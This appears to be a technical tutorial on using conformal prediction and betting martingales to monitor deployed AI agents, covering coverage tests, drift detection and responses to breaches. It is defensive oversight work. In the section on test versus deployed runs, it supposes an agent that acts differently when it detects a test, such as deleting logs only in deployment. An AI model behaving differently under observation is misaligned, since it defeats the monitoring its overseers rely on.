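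Poorly calibrated confidence doesn't invalidate a conformal threshold, which depends only on how scores rank the runs. Poor ranking does more damage, because the rule must then reject many good runs to keep out failures. With Llama, a randomly chosen step from a successful run had a higher stated probability than one from a failed run only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A simple model that used only the number of steps so far ranked such pairs correctly 77% of the time. On the questions, Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step count did. An operator therefore has to compare candidate scores for the task at hand, on runs kept out of calibration.

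Lin and colleagues also counted applications of conformal methods in their core collection of 120 papers. Six papers applied them to retrieval, one to tool use, and none to planning or coordination between agents. They note that the low counts may partly reflect their search terms. They see history-dependent steps as a major obstacle. An operator can avoid this obstacle by calibrating on whole runs, if the runs are exchangeable.

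## Checking an envelope in use

An operator can test a coverage claim by counting how many new runs fall inside the envelope. Suppose the operator of the maintenance agent keeps the threshold from the 199 calibration runs and records the next 200 runs. At 90% coverage, about 180 of those runs should fall inside, but the operator counts 170.

### Testing a claim of 90%

If each run independently had a 0.90 chance of staying inside the envelope, the number of runs inside would follow a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of 4.2. The probability of 170 or fewer would be 0.016, which looks like strong evidence against the claim.

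But the claimed 0.90 is an average over calibration sets, and the coverage of any one threshold varies around it according to a Beta(180, 20) distribution. All 200 new runs are checked against the same threshold, so its coverage affects them all. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) shows that, for exchangeable runs without ties, the number of covered runs follows a beta-binomial distribution, which here has a standard deviation of 6.0. The probability that 170 or fewer runs are covered is then 0.066, so about one in 15 properly calibrated envelopes would cover this few.

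| Fresh runs inside | Probability of so few, binomial | Probability of so few, allowing for calibration luck |
|---|---|---|
| 170 of 200 | 0.016 | 0.066 |
| 850 of 1,000 | less than 0.000001 | 0.025 |

The binomial test checks whether this threshold covers 90% of future runs, and it probably doesn't. The beta-binomial test checks whether the runs are still exchangeable, and coverage of 170 out of 200 runs is only weak evidence that they aren't. More test runs quickly show whether the threshold covers 90%, but they help much less with exchangeability because they don't reduce the random variation from the calibration set. According to Marques, it takes 128 calibration runs to bring a threshold's coverage within five percentage points of 90% with probability 0.95, and 3,448 to bring it within one point.

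Marques's proof also gives the probability that the next run stays inside the envelope after such a test. If the runs are exchangeable, it is (180 + 170)/400, or 87.5%. An operator can restore the average to 90% by adding every test batch to the calibration set, whatever the result, and recomputing the threshold, which with 399 runs is the 360th smallest score.

The test runs have to come after the calibration runs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) instead recommends splitting the data at random many times and comparing the average coverage with its theoretical value. That check finds programming errors but can't find drift, because shuffling mixes old runs with new ones.

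### How many runs a rare failure needs

An operator may want an envelope that only one ordinary run in 10,000 leaves, a rate of α = 0.0001. A finite threshold requires at least (1−α)/α calibration runs, which is 9,999 at this rate.

An envelope built from 9,999 runs is still unreliable, because its threshold is the largest score recorded. If the runs are independent, the probability that this threshold covers less than 99.99% of future runs is 0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. Lowering that probability to 5% takes 29,956 runs. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.0001, the operator also needs 29,956 fresh runs without a miss.

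Few agents stay the same for that long. A change of 0.0001 in total variation distance can raise the miss rate to twice the permitted level, and no operator could detect a change that small in the records. For failures this rare, an operator has to rely on something other than past frequencies, such as withholding a permission from the agent.

### What an overall rate can hide

If 5% of the maintenance agent's tasks are database migrations, a 90% envelope can miss every one of them and still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 94.7% of the other runs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical version, in which a doctor's 95% intervals are always wrong for patients under 25.

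Ideally, an envelope would guarantee 90% coverage for every possible task, but Vladimir Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved that no useful method can do this without assumptions about the data. Suppose the agent behaves completely differently on one task in a million, and those rare tasks are all nearly identical to the task at hand. The 199 calibration runs almost certainly include none of them, so the runs look the same whether or not such tasks exist. An envelope with guaranteed coverage for this exact task must therefore allow for any behavior. In Vovk's version, when the outcome is a number, the predicted set has infinite length with probability at least 1−α. The only exceptions are tasks that recur exactly, because the operator can calibrate on past runs of the same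 task.

A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group of tasks that makes up at least a share δ of the total. An operator can reach it by raising overall coverage. If at most a share αδ of all runs miss, misses can make up at most a share α of any such group. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this requires overall coverage of 99.5%, which makes the intervals 71% wider than at 90% if errors are Gaussian. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can do substantially better, because the guarantee must hold for any group of tasks that large.

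Average coverage limits how many tasks can have low coverage. If the average is 90%, at most 20% of tasks can have coverage below 50%, because otherwise more than 10% of all runs would fall outside the envelope. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) gives the general rule that, when average coverage is 1 − α, at most a share δ of situations can have coverage below 1 − α/δ. A 90% envelope can therefore have zero coverage for up to 10% of tasks, and the operator can't tell from the rule which ones.

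Colombo also gives a bound that uses the variance of coverage across situations. With a variance of 0.01, at most 20% of situations, rather than 50%, can have coverage below 70%. But the variance is hard to estimate. Colombo averages hits and misses over a few similar cases, about five of them in a dataset of 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise. Even if coverage were at the 95% target everywhere, averages of five would have a variance of 0.0095. The reported values are 0.012 to 0.015, so most of the measured variance is probably sampling noise.

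### Guarantees for chosen groups

Guarantees remain possible for groups that the operator names in advance. A separate threshold for each group is enough if the groups don't overlap. When they overlap, Barber and colleagues give each task the largest threshold among its groups, which is safe but often makes the envelope too wide.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, fit the thresholds of all groups together. Each group adds an amount to a task's threshold or subtracts one. For example, the basic threshold could be 2.0, with 0.5 more for database tasks and 0.8 more for tasks that run at night, so a database task at night gets 3.3. The method chooses these amounts by quantile regression on the calibration scores plus a hypothetical score for the new run. This preserves the guarantee, as in full conformal prediction. Coverage is then at least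 1−α in every named group, and it exceeds 1−α by at most

(number of groups) / [(n+1) × (the group's share of tasks)].

If there are four groups and one makes up 10% of tasks, coverage for that group can exceed the target by at most two percentage points with 1,999 calibration runs. With 199 runs, the limit is 20 points, so the group's envelope could contain everything. A randomized version has exactly the target coverage. Gibbs and colleagues found that with ordinary quantile regression, which leaves out the hypothetical score, coverage can fall far below the target even in large samples.

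These groups depend only on what the operator knows before the run. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups that also depend on the outcome, such as runs that end up changing a production system.

The operator should count misses by group in the test as well. The 200 fresh runs contain only about ten migrations. If the threshold for migrations covers 90% of them, the probability that seven or fewer of ten stay inside is 0.07, and the probability that six or fewer do is 0.013. So a test of this size can detect a serious failure on migrations, but not a moderate one.

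### Betting against exchangeability

An operator who repeats a 5% test after every run will eventually get a false alarm. A test martingale avoids this by turning the test into a fair game. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the runs have stopped being exchangeable:

1. After each run, compute the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score. This is the run's p-value.
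2. If the p-value is at most 0.10, double the money. Otherwise, take away one ninth of it.
3. Raise an alarm if the money ever reaches $20.

If the runs are exchangeable, each run has a 1 in 10 chance of a p-value of at most 0.10, regardless of the earlier p-values. Each bet then multiplies the money by an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair game has at most a 1/20 chance of ever multiplying the money by 20, however long it lasts, so the operator can check after every run. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this bound for any betting rule whose factor averages at most 1 and never increases with the p-value.

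Suppose the agent changes and p-values of at most 0.10 become twice as common. While old runs still dominate the comparison, the money typically grows by about 4.5% per run and reaches $20 after roughly 67 runs. Another fair bet, which multiplies the money by 1.5 minus the p-value, would take nearly 3,000 runs to reach $20 under the same change. One can also bet on large p-values, which become common when an agent grows more predictable.

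The scheme is slow to detect changes that come late. During a calm period, the example bet typically loses 3.6% per run. After 500 calm runs, only about a millionth of a cent is left, and the same change then takes about 480 runs to detect instead of 67. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) shows that this is a general problem with constant bets, since their delay grows in proportion to the length of the calm period. One remedy is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new bettor with $1 at every run and raises an alarm when their combined money reaches a limit c. Its guarantee is weaker because it will eventually give a false alarm, though on average not before c runs.

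Slow drift is also hard to detect, because new runs join the pool of scores that later runs are compared with, which makes the later runs look normal. Comparing every run with a fixed set of calibration runs avoids this, but then chance quirks in that set affect all the p-values, and betting on them is no longer a fair game. Conditional conformal test martingales, which *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* builds on, correct for this with a penalty.

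### Alarms that allow for a known shift

A martingale tests whether the runs are exchangeable, which doesn't show whether a change is harmful. If the agent starts getting more easy tasks, the runs are no longer exchangeable and the operator may get an alarm, although the envelope works better than before. A martingale can also miss a harmful change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated a change that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and only a small fraction of the martingales detected it.

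*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses the unnecessary alarms by weighting the p-values. One martingale monitors only the inputs, which for an agent are the task descriptions. When it detects a change in the mix of tasks, the system starts to estimate likelihood ratios and uses them to weight the old scores. The main martingale then tests whether the weighted scores still fit. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the agent probably now handles the same tasks differently. If both raise an alarm, the mix of tasks has probably changed too much for the weights to correct.

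In a test on medical-expenditure data, the mix of cases shifted toward easier ones and coverage rose above its 90% target. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted one narrowed the intervals and did not raise an alarm. For harmful changes, Prinster and colleagues compared the martingales with a sequential test of the miss rate. On three datasets, the weighted martingale needed 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the change, while the direct test needed 537, 603 and 803. The ordinary martingale was as fast as the weighted one, so the weights reduced unnecessary alarms but did not speed up detection.

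The main theorem in *WATCH* assumes that each new observation may depend on which observations came before, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this condition, which Prinster and colleagues later added. The paper's experiments don't violate it, but an agent that remembers its latest job better than earlier ones does.

The operator also has to keep the scoring method fixed. If the scores come from a model that learns from recent runs, they can change when the agent hasn't, or stay the same while the agent gets worse. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this case, in which the system being observed produces its own scores.

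### Raising an alarm during a run

These martingales take one step per run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, place a bet at every step of a single run to decide whether to stop it. Their target is failure rather than unusual behavior. From past runs labeled as successes or failures, an algorithm learns a set of readable rules, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed". At each step, the signal is on if any rule applies. The money is multiplied by

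e^(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ),

where X is 1 if the signal is on and 0 if it is off, p₀ is a reference rate for the signal, and λ is the size of the bet.

Chen and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Ministral 3 8B, on 300 software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. With p₀ = 0.78 and λ = 0.328, the money grows by 6.5% when the signal is on and shrinks by 23% when it is off. The money can reach the alarm level of 100 only if the signal is on for at least 73 steps, and over a long run the signal has to be on more than 81% of the time. The monitor is therefore designed for agents that are persistently stuck, and it would miss a single disastrous command.

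The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, which cut token use by 34%. The success rate among the runs it let finish was 21.6%, compared with 18.3% without the monitor. The rate rose because the monitor stopped a larger share of the failing runs than of the successful ones, but the number of solved bugs fell from 22 to 19.

The rate of false stops was 3 in 22, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 35%. The theorem doesn't narrow this range much. It assumes that runs are exchangeable within each class and that the learned signal barely changes when one training run is left out. With only 34 successful training runs, even a perfectly stable signal gives a limit on false stops of about 34% at 90% confidence under the simplified form of the bound, before the error from the betting itself is added.

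### What a breach sets off

A run that leaves the envelope usually triggers a response, and the response changes the data. If the operator stops the run, nobody learns how far outside the envelope it would have gone or whether it would have ended well. The labels in *Learn then Bet* describe how a run ends without intervention, so each intervention a monitor triggers removes a label that its next version would need.

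Leaving stopped runs out of the next calibration set does more damage. Suppose the agent never changes and the first envelope covers 90% of its runs. If the operator calibrates the second envelope only on runs that stayed inside the first, the second covers 90% of those, or 81% of all runs. If the operator keeps doing this, the fifth envelope covers only 59%. Giving every stopped run an infinite score, as with truncated logs, prevents this shrinkage. But the operator stops about 10% of runs, so the new threshold is infinite about half the time.

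A better solution is to let a random share of these runs continue where they can do no harm, such as in a test copy of the system. If one in five continues, each counts five times in the next calibration. The operator also learns how many alarms were unnecessary.

Outcomes can also be missing because checking them takes a person's time. Suppose a reviewer checks each run with a known probability p that doesn't depend on the outcome. Adaptive conformal inference can then skip the unchecked runs and divide its step size γ by p when it updates after a checked one. On average, the level moves as if someone had checked every run.

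The correction makes adaptation slower or rougher. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, one checked miss lowers the level by 0.45, which is far too much at α = 0.10. Reducing γ to 0.005 restores the usual step size but raises the bound on the expected error in average miscoverage after 1,000 runs from 0.019 to 0.19. The correction fails if reviewers pick runs to check because those runs turned out badly.

### Test runs and deployed runs

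Exchangeability can fail before the first deployed run. Operators often calibrate on test runs, and an agent may behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test. More test runs don't help, because they only improve the estimate of its behavior under test. If the agent deletes logs in 3% of deployed runs but never in a test, an envelope with 99% coverage in testing may cover only 96% in use.

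The beta-binomial test can directly check whether an agent behaves differently in deployment than in testing, with test runs as the calibration runs and the first deployed runs as the fresh ones. A martingale that starts on the test runs and continues into deployment can detect a difference sooner. Both methods detect only differences that affect the score. It is safer to calibrate on early deployed runs, under supervision and with limited permissions, though the agent may behave differently once supervision ends.

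### What a coverage report should state

A run inside the envelope resembles past runs, but it can still be harmful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs do harm and half of those fall outside a 90% envelope. The operator then investigates about 100 runs, finds 5 harmful ones and misses the other 5. To support a claim about safety, the operator needs to define harm separately from the envelope and count the harmful runs both inside and outside it.

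A reader can judge a coverage claim only if the report states at least the following.

| Item | Example for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Unit | One complete run, from the start of the task to the end |
| Kind of coverage | Whole-run coverage, averaged over calibration sets and kinds of task |
| α | 0.10 |
| Number of runs | 199 for calibration and 200 later ones for testing, of which 170 stayed inside (4 of 10 for migrations) |
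| Policy version | The same model, instructions, tools and permissions in all 399 runs, all of them deployed |
| Assumed shift | None. If one task in twenty is of a new kind, guaranteed coverage falls to 85% |
| Response to a breach | The system stops the run and a person reviews it. One stopped run in five, chosen at random, continues in a test copy |
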